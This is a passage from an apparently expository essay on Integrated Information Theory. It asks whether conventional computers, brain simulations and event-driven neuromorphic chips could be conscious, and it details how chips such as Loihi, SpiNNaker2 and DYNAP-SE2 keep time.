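In the first row, the swap comes later in the window. The calculation of B's next macro state replaces A with noise after the first update, so B receives a random value instead of the one A has been holding. No mapping can restore the lost value. In the second row, B reads A's present value at once and keeps it until the end of the window. But each register's next value now depends entirely on the other, so each alone has a φs of 0 and fails the admissibility test.

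Fixing the window to the clock would not be enough for this circuit, because the registers qualify as units only while they are not interacting. A target whose gates depend partly on their own previous values might pass the test at the moment of the swap, but the interaction would still count at only one phase in eight.

At the finest grain, the pair is a complex with a φs of 2 whenever a swap is due, provided that no coarser system has a φs at least as high. For the other seven updates the registers are separate complexes, so the clock makes the original complex intermittent.

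The ban on shared background units does not remove the clock, even though both registers depend on it. If the clock belongs to A's macro unit, it keeps the inputs from its own parts, which are the only inputs it needs, so it ticks normally for B as well. If it belongs to neither macro unit, noise replaces its inputs and its ticks become random.

### Clock, bottleneck or wiring

Unlike the 117-gate computer, the clocked pair keeps the target's wiring, so A connects directly to B as in the original. In the computer, no wire runs directly from P′ to Q′. If P affects Q in the target, the computer reproduces this effect by looking it up in a table.

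A table responds differently, as a textbook multiplexer for a four-bit state shows. It contains 16 AND gates, one per row, and each turns on only if all four bits match its row. At any moment one row matches and the other 15 gates are off. If noise replaces the signal from one register, only two of the 16 gates can change, the one for the matching row and the one for the row that differs from it in just that bit.

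Even with noise on all four inputs, a gate that is off would turn on only one time in 16. The loss on the effect side is therefore log₂(16/15), or 0.093 bits for four wires, compared with a full bit for each wire in the pair that swaps values. A set that contains many such gates can be partitioned with very little loss. With ten inputs per gate, the loss would be only 0.0014 bits. In this case a larger fan-in makes the circuit less integrated, the opposite of what the conjecture by Tononi and Koch would suggest, so integration depends on what a gate computes as well as on how many connections it has.

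Wiring can also greatly change a system's Φ and how it divides into complexes, even without a clock or multiplexer. Albantakis and colleagues compare three small systems that respond identically to the same input and go through equivalent sequences of states. The first two are three-unit complexes with a φs of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third has a φs of 0 and splits into two complexes, because unit A sends signals to B and C but receives none from them.

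The clock, the shared multiplexer and the wiring explain different parts of the result. The clock is enough to give the whole machine a φs of 0, and it also interrupts the loop through the data registers. The multiplexer blocks the most natural macro units. The wiring is the main cause of the mismatch with the target, because a stored-program computer represents the target's connections as data and has no physical connections that correspond to them. If it had such connections, as the clocked pair does, it could match the target at the finest grain at least some of the time.

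Comparing PQRS with WXYZ cannot separate these causes, because the computer has the same clock, multiplexer and wiring in both cases. One could separate them by comparing a clocked machine that has the target's own wiring with an unclocked machine that uses a multiplexer. If the first were much more integrated than the second, the clock would matter less than how the parts interact.

The 24 complexes appear at the grain of single gate updates, and a simulated step takes eight of these. This supports the original conjecture's expectation of many small complexes, but not its more specific claim that their grain is that of the clock.

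### From 117 gates to a large processor

Marshall and colleagues argue that the result holds for a computer of any size. They write that one can, in principle, enlarge the computer until it can simulate any target, and the features that break it up will remain. They infer that standard digital computers do not support a complex with a high Φ, however sophisticated their functions. They limit this conclusion to classical computers with a von Neumann (stored-program) architecture.

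The argument works best as a claim about what is possible. If one design can simulate anything and never becomes integrated, then on IIT's account no function guarantees consciousness. But one such design does not prove that every conventional computer lacks a large complex, because other designs may have connections that the small machine lacks.

Scaling up would change the design. A complete table has 64 entries for 4 gates, about 21 million for 20 gates and about 44 trillion for 40 gates. A practical simulator has to calculate each model neuron's state from that neuron's inputs instead, using arithmetic circuits, a large memory and control circuits that select the next instruction.

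In such processors, the results of calculations affect which instructions run, and the instructions determine the next calculations. When data arrive late from memory, parts of the processor wait, which affects what they request later. These loops connect many more gates than those in the 117-gate machine. They may still have a low φs, since shared channels and one-way connections are common in processors too. But the analysis of the small machine gives no φs value for them, so the claim about large processors remains an extrapolation.

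The change in the definition of φs is a more serious problem for the comparison. The target and the computer both consist of deterministic gates, and under the revision by Mayner and colleagues every deterministic system has a φs of 0. The computer's 24 small complexes and the target's complex of P, Q, R and S therefore all disappear. The two systems no longer differ at the finest grain, so the example can't show that a computer lacks an experience that its target has.

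A fair comparison would need a target with some randomness. Making every gate noisy would ruin the simulation. If each gate made an error in 1% of its updates, the target would complete 96% of its steps without error. The computer needs 117 × 8 = 936 gate updates per step, so it would complete fewer than one step in 10,000 without error. Many of these errors would be harmless, but a designer would still want reliable gates, with a separate source of random bits to imitate the target's noise.

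Reliable gates score close to 0 under the revised formula, so IIT would probably still imply that the computer doesn't share the target's experience, but for a different reason and at a different timescale. As calculated earlier, the grain of an isolated and highly reliable memory cell could be about an hour. For hardware like that, the revised theory doesn't support the idea of tiny complexes at the speed of the clock.

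## Testing the claim that a brain simulation is not conscious

IIT researchers deny consciousness to brain simulations in general, including simulations on machines far larger than the 117-gate computer. Tononi and Koch (2015) compare the case to gravity. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend spacetime around itself, and in their view a computer that simulates a brain does not become conscious either. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

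1. An experience is a structure of intrinsic cause-effect power.
2. Only physical units, which someone could in principle manipulate and observe, have cause-effect power.
3. The simulated neurons are not units of the computer at any grain.
4. A computer can therefore simulate a brain perfectly without having that brain's experience.

The comparison with gravity persuades only someone who already accepts premise 1. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like gravity, which a simulated star lacks, or more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator does perform.

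IIT researchers support premise 3 in two ways. *What we are is more than what we do* treats it almost as a matter of definition, because a simulation is virtual and so has no causal structure of its own. This argument is insufficient even by IIT's standards, because a simulated neuron corresponds to physical states of a memory, and if the gates around that memory passed the tests for macro units, they would be physical units with real cause-effect power. Premise 3 therefore needs a calculation, or an argument from the rules for macro units, for each kind of machine.

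The conclusion also leaves open whether the computer has some other experience, unrelated to the brain it simulates. Ruling this out requires the further claim that the computer contains no large complex of any kind. Tononi and Koch say only that they suspect this. In the abstract of their preprint, they write that such computers "would experience next to nothing", which allows for many tiny complexes.

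### Whether the program has causes of its own

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's states influence one another, whatever the system is made of. They dispute premise 3, arguing that a simulated neuron is as much a cause as the gates that implement it, because changing its stored voltage would make other simulated neurons fire differently.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma, presents a current version of this view. Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself. With enough ingenuity, an observer can label the states of a rock so that they match the steps of any program. Kanai and Ma rule this out by counting only states that are real divisions in the machine and that respond lawfully to interventions. A machine realizes a brain's organization if its states,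 inputs, interventions and readouts match the brain's one to one, and if the match also holds for what would happen under interventions that nobody carries out.

They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this organization, the machine has the same conscious properties as the brain. They acknowledge that this result follows almost immediately from the assumption, and they leave open whether any stored-program computer meets the standard.

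The 117-gate computer shows how demanding that standard is. If someone forces register P′ to a new value at the start of a simulated step, the effects match those of forcing P in the target. Forcing it halfway through the look-up has no counterpart in the target. An experimenter can also cut the target's wire from P to Q in one place, but may have to rewrite up to eight stored bits to get the same effect in the computer. Kanai and Ma include lesions among the possible interventions, and they reject a different kind of copy because changing one part of the original would require coordinated changes to many parts of the copy. By that reasoning, the 117-gate computer may not realize its target's organization even on their functionalist view.

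Contrary to IIT, Kanai and Ma suggest that a unit could be a mixture of several hardware variables. IIT's macro units can already depend on many gates, but two units may not share a gate, and dropping this restriction would give some circuits more than one φs value. For example, the two gates A and B that swap values at every step have a φs of 2 under the 2023 formula. One can also describe them with two mixed variables: U, which is 1 when A and B differ, and V, which equals A. A swap never changes U, and it flips V whenever U is 1. V never influences U, so a calculation based on U and V gives the pair a φs of 0.

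Aaronson rejects IIT but understands why Tononi insists on physical gates. The same computation can be described in terms of electrons, transistors, machine instructions or source code, and Aaronson sees no reason for Φ to be the same in all of these descriptions. Kanai and Ma do not say how to choose among the possible sets of units.

Kanai and Ma also question exclusion. If a system could have experiences at several grains at once, a simulation could be conscious at the coarse grain of its simulated neurons, regardless of what happened among the gates. They claim that the case against simulated consciousness depends on exclusion, but not that exclusion is false.

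For the 117-gate computer, a functionalist would have to reject more than the rule that only one grain counts. The macro units built around the computer's registers fail IIT's rules for units before any comparison of grains begins, so the functionalist must reject those rules too. The ban on shared parts and the exclusion rule are both meant to avoid counting causal power twice, so someone who gives up one may have little reason to keep the other. The drawback is that a human brain could then have many overlapping experiences at different grains, most of which nobody has reported.

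### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers in which tiny devices take over a living person's neurons one at a time. Each device digitizes the signals that reach its neuron, sends them to an external computer, and passes the computer's output on to other neurons. As more neurons move to the computer, the connections between them become software too. The person's behavior never changes. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or persist, and Shanahan takes IIT to imply that it fades.

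This version depends on the external computer. If each neuron were replaced by its own chip, wired directly to the others, IIT might count the result as a conscious silicon brain, provided that each chip qualified as a unit. Shanahan moves the connections into software so that replacing the neurons also removes the physical feedback.

Under IIT, consciousness could change suddenly instead of fading gradually. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibers between the two halves of a brain slowly weakened, one experience would suddenly split into two, at the point where each half had a higher Φ than the whole. Similarly, replacing one more neuron could make a whole region drop out of the complex. Whether the change was gradual or sudden, the person would not report it, because Shanahan stipulates that behavior stays the same throughout.

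Shanahan then imagines that someone secretly carries out the procedure on Tononi. The resulting twin still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When the twin learns what is in his head, he must doubt the brain scan, deny his own consciousness or drop his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to drop the objection.

Shanahan also proposes a bet. Tononi would receive $10,000 to undergo the procedure again, knowing that someone will torture the twin and erase the memory before the biological neurons start working again. If IIT is right, nobody suffers. Shanahan predicts that even the theory's most dedicated supporter would refuse. But a refusal would be weak evidence against IIT, because someone who is 95% sure of the theory still sees a 5% chance of real torture and could reasonably turn down $10,000 to avoid that risk.

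Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is stronger and targets premise 1. Tononi is certain that he is conscious, although he has never measured his own Φ. The twin makes the same claim through a matching chain of causes. If a high Φ plays no part in producing the claim, it is hard to see why Tononi's claim is knowledge and the twin's is a mistake.

A defender of IIT could answer that the two claims have different causes. *Only what exists can cause* argues that in a conscious brain the person, not the neurons, is the true cause of a willed action. A defender could also say that experience is certain to whoever has it, whether or not they report it. But both answers assume IIT's account of what exists, and neither identifies any difference in what the twin would say or do.

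### Feed-forward copies and the limits of behavioral tests

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this lack of a behavioral difference to object to IIT as a scientific theory. SelfAwarePatterns' *The unfolding argument* (2019), a blog post about their paper, notes that they also object to recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain.

A network with feedback reuses the same parts at every step. An engineer can "unfold" it by building a separate set of parts for each step, so that signals only travel forward. Kanai and Ma give an example with two variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. For 1,000 steps, the unfolded copy needs 2,002 parts to hold the successive values of x and y. It produces the same outputs as the original, but its φs is 0 because later parts never affect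 earlier ones.

Researchers rely on people's reports and other behavior to learn what they experience. Since the original and the copy behave identically, no experiment of this kind could confirm that only the original is conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or beyond the reach of science. If their argument is right, the grounds for believing premise 1 are weak even if the premise is true.

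IIT's proponents had already accepted that such copies are possible. Tononi and Koch describe a feed-forward system that could pass for a human for a limited time with a Φ of 0, and they infer that no Turing test can establish consciousness. They would first test IIT on their own experience and on other healthy people, then extrapolate to animals and machines. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) agree that behavior is an essential tool for studying experience, but warn against explaining only the behavior.

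In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) construct feed-forward copies that have exactly as many states as the original. Their method works when the states fall into nested blocks whose members always move together. Because these copies are no larger than the original, they rule out the explanation that a high Φ simply reflects an efficient design, which the usually much larger size of unfolded copies might suggest.

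The two gates that swap values are a simple case. The variables U and V shared a gate when they only described A and B, but they can also be two real gates in a new circuit. Gate U keeps its value, and gate V flips whenever U is 1. Each row of the following table shows corresponding states of the two circuits.

| A and B now | A and B next | U and V now | U and V next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
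| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every transition in one circuit has a counterpart in the other. Under the 2023 formula, A and B together have a φs of 2, whereas U and V together have a φs of 0 and split into two single-gate complexes. Hanson and Walker argue that such circuits differ mathematically only in the binary labels of their states, and that a measure of consciousness should not depend on labels.

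IIT's defenders can reply that the labels stand for physical parts. Forcing A to a different value changes only B at the next step, while doing the same to U changes both U and V. An engineer could detect this difference in wiring without looking at behavior. But that measurement would show only that the circuits have different cause-effect structures, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters for experience.

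Kanai and Ma's functionalism has the same problem. They answer the unfolding argument by pointing out that y is one lasting part of the original but many separate parts of the copy, so the two systems also differ in their framework. But they provide no experiment to confirm that only one of the systems is conscious. The unfolding argument therefore does not support their view over IIT. If it favors any kind of functionalism, it is the kind based only on inputs and outputs.

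Evidence from people could still favor IIT over its rivals, for example by showing that the theory correctly identifies which parts of the brain matter for consciousness. The extrapolation to a computer would rest entirely on that evidence, because nothing the computer did could count for or against it.

### Grids of simple gates

In May 2014, Aaronson argued against premise 1 in a different way in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, claiming that very simple systems can have more integrated information than a human brain. One of his examples is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers called a Vandermonde matrix, as some error-correcting codes for CDs and DVDs do. A great deal of information passes between the two parts of this system, however it is divided. Using a simplified definition of Φ, he calculated that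 a slight variant of the system has a Φ equal to half its total information content.

A real circuit would need many gates with only a few wires each, which might lower its Φ. Aaronson replied that some sparse networks spread information almost as well as dense ones, with only three wires per gate. One could add feedback by repeatedly using the outputs as the next inputs.

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi's response accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a plain square grid of them would be too. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, because a cut through the middle crosses about that many wires. A million gates would give a Φ of around 1,000. By the same estimate, Φ stays tiny for gates in a single line, however long the line is.

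Tononi also offered a positive reason to believe that the grid is conscious. Someone looking at a blank wall experiences a vast number of locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Something physical must account for this structure, and Tononi argues that the causal relations within a grid can.

Aaronson was not persuaded. He thinks a theory of consciousness has to get the clear cases right, just as a thermometer has to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. He also accuses Tononi of a double standard, because Tononi counts it in IIT's favor that the theory denies consciousness to the cerebellum, which people can lose with little effect on their experience. But their experience after the loss shows only that the cerebellum does not contribute to *their* consciousness. Concluding that it has none of its own requires the kind of common sense that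 Tononi rejects for grids. This objection weakens one of IIT's best-known successes, but not the evidence about which brain regions a person's own experience depends on. Pautz (2018) describes IIT as simple and elegant but also lists Aaronson's result among its problems.

Albantakis and colleagues hold that satisfying IIT's postulates is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Conscious grids are a problem for the claim that the right causal structure is sufficient, but the argument against simulated minds requires only that it be necessary. If consciousness requires a large complex and a computer has none, the computer isn't conscious, whether or not grids are. Aaronson writes that if a high Φ were merely necessary, a brain simulation on a two-dimensional grid of gates might be conscious, but one on a Turing machine with a one-dimensional tape certainly would not be. He finds this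 bizarre too, but says he could accept it if IIT had enough successes elsewhere.

The contrast between lines and grids comes from the 2014 definitions and is no longer reliable. The ring of identical gates described earlier is one-dimensional, but it has an extremely large Φ under the 2023 formula.

Neither Aaronson's examples nor Tononi's response depends on the timing of the gates. A chip designer could put a storage element after every XOR gate and drive these elements with a shared clock, so that the whole grid took one step per clock cycle. As with the clocked artificial brain described earlier, the clock would only be a background unit. Clocking alone therefore does not rule out consciousness under IIT.

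The clock could still interrupt the complex. Like the clocked pair of registers, the storage elements hold their values for most of each cycle, so at a fine grain the grid may be integrated only briefly. Under the revision by Mayner and colleagues, a perfectly reliable grid would have a φs of 0 with or without a clock, so Tononi's conclusion would now hold only for a grid whose gates are noisy enough.

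If a processor simulated a brain and also contained a grid of this kind, then according to IIT, the grid could be conscious whatever program the rest of the processor was running. By Tononi's account, the grid might experience something like empty space, but it would have none of the simulated person's thoughts.

### What a calculation for a large processor would settle

Suppose someone managed to compute φs at every grain for a large processor that simulates a brain. The table compares two possible results.

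| Objection | What it disputes | No large complex at any grain | A large complex whose units match the simulated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program has causes of its own | how IIT chooses units and their grain, including grain in time | survives | succeeds for this processor |
| Gradual replacement | IIT as a whole | survives | no longer applies to this processor |
| Unfolding | IIT as a whole | survives | survives |
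| Conscious grids | IIT as a whole | survives | survives |

Only the functionalist objection is directly about time. It claims, among other things, that a simulated step, which may take millions of gate updates, can be a single update of a real unit. The calculation would show whether IIT's own rules allow this. The calculation could not justify the rule that only one grain counts, because it would rely on that rule. It would also carry over the assumption that no level finer than the gates has a higher φs.

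If the simulated neurons turned out to be units of a large complex, Shanahan's twin would be conscious on that processor. But Shanahan could repeat the story with a different machine, such as an enlarged version of the 117-gate computer, so losing this example would not weaken his objection to IIT.

A single large complex that matched the simulated brain would refute premise 3 for conventional hardware, and with it the claim that no stored-program computer can share the experience of the brain it simulates. Finding no such complex would confirm premise 3 only for one processor running one program, so other designs would still need their own analysis.

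## How event-driven chips keep time

Many neuromorphic chips have no shared clock, and some give each model neuron its own circuit. To build a causal model of such a chip, one has to know not only that it is event-driven but also which parts wait for which, which neurons share hardware, and what happens between spikes.

### Handshakes and C-elements

In a clocked circuit, a storage element can safely read its input at the tick because the designers made the clock period long enough for the input to settle. Without a shared tick, the sender and the receiver have to signal each other, typically through a handshake whose stages have no fixed length. The sender turns on a request wire, and the receiver takes the data and turns on an acknowledge wire. The sender then turns off its request and the receiver turns off its acknowledgment, so both wires are ready for the next item.

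*DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with 1,024 analog neurons, each of which uses such a handshake every time it fires. The neuron sends the request, and an encoder, which turns spikes into digital messages, acknowledges it.

| Stage | Request | Acknowledge | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | off | off | adds up its input |
| The neuron fires | on | off | stays at its peak |
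| The encoder accepts the spike | on | on | discharges |
| The neuron has discharged | off | on | stays discharged |
| The encoder is ready again | off | off | begins its refractory (rest) period |

The spike lasts until the encoder responds, which can take as little as a few nanoseconds. If the encoder is busy, the neuron has to wait, so the shared circuit also affects the neuron.

Many handshake circuits contain a Muller C-element, a gate whose output goes to 1 when all its inputs are 1, goes to 0 when all its inputs are 0, and otherwise stays the same. The next output of a two-input C-element is therefore the majority of its two inputs and its present output, so its own state is one of the causes of its next state.

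When a C-element controls one stage in a chain, one input is the request from the previous stage, and the other is 1 while the next stage is free. The stage then accepts an item only when one is waiting and the next stage has room for it. In the DYNAP-SE2, a C-element helps delay incoming spikes. If a second spike arrives during the delay, the C-element's output is already in the state that spike would put it in, so the spike is lost. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, for example, a spike that arrives 4 milliseconds after another has no effect.

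A chip without a shared clock can still have many local ones. In a slide presentation, Davies (2018), the director of Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, describes the company's Loihi chip as a "bundled data" design, in which data travel on ordinary wires and the accompanying request arrives after the data have settled. Later slides by Intel (2022) show that each asynchronous controller in a core has its own clock signal for the logic around it. That logic's storage elements still change together, but at times that depend on the handshakes.

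### Sending a spike as an address

A separate wire for every connection between neurons would take up too much space on a chip. Most designs instead use address-event representation, in which a spike travels over shared wires as a short digital word that identifies its sender. The word usually doesn't include the time of the spike, because its arrival time conveys this. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), a paper on a machine from Dresden and Manchester, puts this assumption as "time models itself".

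*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip's current format, in which a basic 40-bit spike packet uses 32 bits to identify its source. A router compares these 32 bits with a table of about 16,000 entries, which list the processors and outgoing links that should receive a copy.

The DYNAP-SE2 uses 24-bit words. One bit marks the format, eight give the position of the target chip, four select cores on that chip, and the remaining 11 are a tag. The target core broadcasts the tag to all its 16,384 synapses (256 neurons with 64 synapses each), and every synapse that stores that tag responds. Users can give several neurons the same tag, but the receiving core then cannot distinguish their spikes.

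Spikes that share wires are sent one at a time, so if two neurons fire at once, one spike is delayed. The delay is usually short compared with a neuron's response time. But IIT limits how macro units may share intermediaries, so the causal model should include the encoders, routers and wires as well as the neurons.

### The main designs

The following table compares the best-known designs. Its last column gives the number of model neurons that take turns on one physical circuit or processor.

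| Chip | Clocked parts | Asynchronous parts | Analog parts | Model time step | Neurons per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | global tick, some core circuits | spike delivery, other core circuits | none | 1 ms | up to 256 |
| Loihi | embedded processors | neuron cores, network | none | variable | up to 1,024 |
| Loihi 2 | embedded processors | neuron cores, network | none | variable, minimum under 200 ns | up to 8,192 |
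| SpiNNaker2 | processors, routers | buffers between clock regions | none | typically 1 ms | about 1,000, in software |
| BrainScaleS-2 | embedded processors | analog neurons' firing times | neurons, synapses | none for the neurons | 1 |
| DYNAP-SE2 | none in the neurons or routing | spike routing | neurons, synapses | none | 1 |

IBM's TrueNorth chip has 4,096 cores and about a million digital neurons. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, a 2015 review, describes the chip's gates as fully asynchronous but also mentions a global clock that ticks 1,000 times a second. "Fully asynchronous" seems too strong even for the gates, because the abstract of IBM's design paper, *TrueNorth*, refers to "mixed asynchronous-synchronous circuits".

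*Mapping Generative Models onto a Network of Digital Spiking Neurons* (2015) explains how event-driven and clocked timing work together. During each millisecond, spikes reach their target cores and take effect there without waiting for a tick. The global clock then aligns the next set of spikes. Each core uses one digital neuron circuit for up to 256 neurons in turn (time-multiplexing), so the million neurons share only about 4,000 circuits.

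Loihi has model time steps but no global clock. In the sequence Davies (2019) presents, the cores update their neurons, check which ones have crossed their thresholds, and send out the spikes. They then exchange "barrier" messages, and the next step begins only when this exchange is complete. The steps therefore take a variable amount of real time (*Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs*, 2020). If one core needs three microseconds and the rest need one, the rest wait for it. With a fixed clock period, every step would have to last as long as the busiest one.

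Loihi 2 keeps the synchronization barrier but moves much of its work from the cores to the routers. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* gives the minimum chip-wide step as under 200 nanoseconds, about 5,000 times shorter than a millisecond. A 200-nanosecond step is still 10,000 times as long as a logic gate's delay of 20 picoseconds.

Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, estimate the length of a step with the formula

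T = max(N₁t₁, N₂t₂, N₃t₃, L/B, t₀)

The first three terms are the times the busiest core needs for neuron updates, synaptic operations and synaptic memory reads. In each, N is the number of operations and t is the time for one. L is the number of bits on the busiest link, B is the link's capacity, and t₀ is the time for the barrier. The formula gives a lower bound because real operations do not overlap perfectly, but its predictions correlated with measured times at 0.97 or better. Moving a network to different cores can change L, and therefore the real length of a step, even if the simulated neurons behave identically.

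SpiNNaker2 consists mainly of conventional processors. The first SpiNNaker chip had 18, and the new one has 152. Together, those 152 can simulate more than 150,000 neurons in time steps of one millisecond. The processors run at 150 or 300 megahertz, and asynchronous buffers connect regions whose clocks are not aligned. At each model step, a timer wakes the processors. Each then handles the spikes that arrived during the previous step, updates its neurons in software, and sends out any new spikes.

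Unlike Loihi's cores, these processors do not wait for one another. Scholze and colleagues warn that an overloaded processor can get out of phase with the rest, so a repeated simulation may not give exactly the same result. When they simulated a gesture-recognition network of 7,859 neurons at 150 megahertz, many processors needed almost two milliseconds per step, so the researchers lengthened the step to three milliseconds. At 300 megahertz, one millisecond was enough.

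Each processor's speed was also set at every simulated step according to how many spikes it had received. One millisecond contains 150,000 clock cycles at the lower speed and 300,000 at the higher one. The same step could therefore cover twice as many cycles on one processor as on its neighbor, so there was no single conversion from clock cycles to simulated steps.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg, does not calculate its neurons' states step by step. Its 512 neuron circuits have voltages and currents that follow the equations of a model neuron directly. Without the terms for spike generation and adaptation, the equation that *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives for the membrane potential V is

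C · dV/dt = g · (V₀ − V) + I

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, g is its leak conductance, V₀ is its resting potential, and I is the input current. The ratio C/g is the time constant, which determines how fast the effect of an input fades. The researchers ran the chip 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a biological time constant of 20 milliseconds would become 20 microseconds on the chip.

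The rest of BrainScaleS-2 is digital, including the communication of spikes. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) also describes embedded processors that can measure several neurons in parallel and apply the learning rules. A causal model of the chip during learning would have to combine continuous voltages with processors that execute instructions.

The DYNAP-SE2 comes from a Zurich group and the company SynSense. It also has a physical circuit for every neuron and synapse, but it runs at about the speed of biological neurons so that it can process signals such as speech as they arrive. Its routing circuits have no clock. Neurons in the same core share most of their settings, such as leak rates, because a million separate settings would be impractical.

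### Three meanings of "event-driven"

People use "event-driven" for chips without a global clock, for chips that compute only when spikes arrive, and for chips whose neurons vary continuously. The designs above show that a chip can have one of these properties without the others.

| Chip | No global clock | Computes only on events | Continuously varying neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | no | synapses only | no |
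| Loihi and Loihi 2 | yes | synapses only | no |
| SpiNNaker2 | partly | synapses only | no |
| BrainScaleS-2 | neurons only | no | yes |
| DYNAP-SE2 | yes | no | yes |

SpiNNaker2 counts as "partly" because its processors derive their clocks from one central source but do not tick in unison. TrueNorth's asynchronous circuits still follow a global tick, while Loihi has no global tick but still runs in global steps.

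Loihi's steps also continue when no neurons fire. In one benchmark, Timcheck and colleagues loaded a Loihi 2 core with 4,095 neurons that never spiked. The core still processed every neuron at every step, and with many neurons, this processing took up most of the time. Only the synaptic operations depend on incoming spikes.

Analog neurons don't compute only on events either. Charge keeps leaking from a neuron's capacitor between spikes, and a constant current can make the neuron fire with no incoming spikes. Richter and colleagues write that computation on their chip takes place only when input events drive a neuron or synapse. This describes the digital traffic well, but it can't be true of a neuron whose membrane leaks continuously.

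### A spike in a time-multiplexed core

Before its turn in a given step, a neuron on a Loihi 2 core is a set of bits in the core's memory. The core's shared circuit reads those bits, adds the neuron's accumulated input, runs a short program for the leak and the threshold, and writes the new state back. The same transistors then do this for the next neuron. According to IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine (2022), the original Loihi's cores pipeline this work, so one neuron can enter the circuit before another has left it.

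If N has crossed its threshold, its core sends a message. Routers pass the message horizontally to the target core's column and then vertically to that core. The target core looks up the weight of the connection from N to M and adds it to a running total for M. Although the spike has arrived, M's potential has not changed yet.

The barrier exchange then ends the step. During the next step, the shared circuit on the second core reads M's potential and the total and calculates a new potential, and M may then fire. In the simulated network, N affects M in a single step, but the physical chain of causes runs through two memories, two shared circuits and several routers.

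In a core with 4,096 neurons, each neuron accounts for only about 1/4,096 of the neuron updates in a step. M's stored potential stays the same outside M's own update, even while arriving spikes add to the total stored beside it. The positions of N and M in their queues affect when these physical changes happen, but normally not the result of the step. SpiNNaker2 works similarly, except that the shared circuit is a whole processor, which also runs the rest of the program.

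### A spike in an analog neuron

When a spike reaches a core in the DYNAP-SE2, the core broadcasts the spike's tag, and a synapse with a matching tag produces a digital pulse. This pulse would be too short to have much effect on an analog neuron, so a capacitor in the synapse stretches it into a longer pulse of current, after a delay if the user has set one. The current charges the input circuits, called dendrites, whose output rises and then decays over milliseconds or longer.

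Current from the dendrites flows into the neuron's main capacitor, and the capacitor's voltage starts to rise at once. Other synapses can add to the same current, while the leak draws charge away. If the voltage reaches the threshold, a feedback circuit drives it to its maximum almost instantly. The neuron then goes through the handshake with the encoder, discharges, and enters its refractory period. Meanwhile, the router reads up to four stored words for this neuron and sends a message for each one in use.

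A neuron can respond without waiting for another to finish using its circuit, although outgoing spikes must still share the encoder and routers. Neighboring neurons can also affect each other without sending each other spikes. Users can switch on a resistive grid that spreads synaptic currents from one neuron to those around it, so a single incoming spike raises the voltage of several neurons.

The physical changes in one such neuron cover an enormous range of times, as the measurements and settings that Richter and colleagues report show.

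| Process | Duration |
|---|---|
| Digital spike pulse | less than a nanosecond to a few nanoseconds |
| Synaptic delay | a few microseconds to one second |
| Refractory period | up to about 1.6 seconds |
| Memory of past input on the main capacitor | up to about five seconds |
| Adjustment of the neuron's own firing rate | about 15 minutes in one test |

Even one-nanosecond steps are too coarse for the shortest pulses, and a model with steps that size would need about 900 billion of them to cover that 15-minute adjustment.

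## What the theory implies for event-driven chips

IIT researchers have long suggested that neuromorphic hardware might be conscious even though, in their view, conventional computers are not. In the abstract of his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch (2018) claimed that building human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures". He was more cautious in a later interview with *Communications of the ACM*, saying that neuromorphic and quantum computers can in principle have far more integrated information than standard chips, and that "maybe" they will lead to conscious machines.

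Tononi has not tied consciousness to biology either. In *What we are is more than what we do*, he and Albantakis accept that a silicon brain could be conscious. They see no room for a further biological requirement, because it could not explain anything more about experience.

None of these statements is based on a calculation for an actual neuromorphic chip. In the interview, Koch again notes that each transistor in a standard chip has few connections, but the transistors in a neuromorphic chip do too. An analog neuron with 64 synapses has more connections than a transistor, but this matters only if the whole neuron circuit counts as one unit.

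### A plan to analyze a neuromorphic computer

In their 2025 research proposal, Marshall and colleagues plan to repeat the study of the 117-gate computer with a model of a neuromorphic computer. They would program the model to reproduce the behavior of a small target system, find the complexes in both, and compare their cause-effect structures. They name BrainScaleS, the Heidelberg platform, as a practical way to run the simulations. They also want to add controlled randomness to the target and the neuromorphic computer, because the revised φs is 0 for deterministic systems.

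They list three possible outcomes:

- The neuromorphic computer has little cause-effect structure of its own.
- It has a rich structure that is unrelated to the target.
- It has a rich structure that matches the target.

Only the third outcome would suggest that the machine shares the target's experience. Under the second, IIT would imply that the machine is conscious, but of something unrelated to what it simulates.

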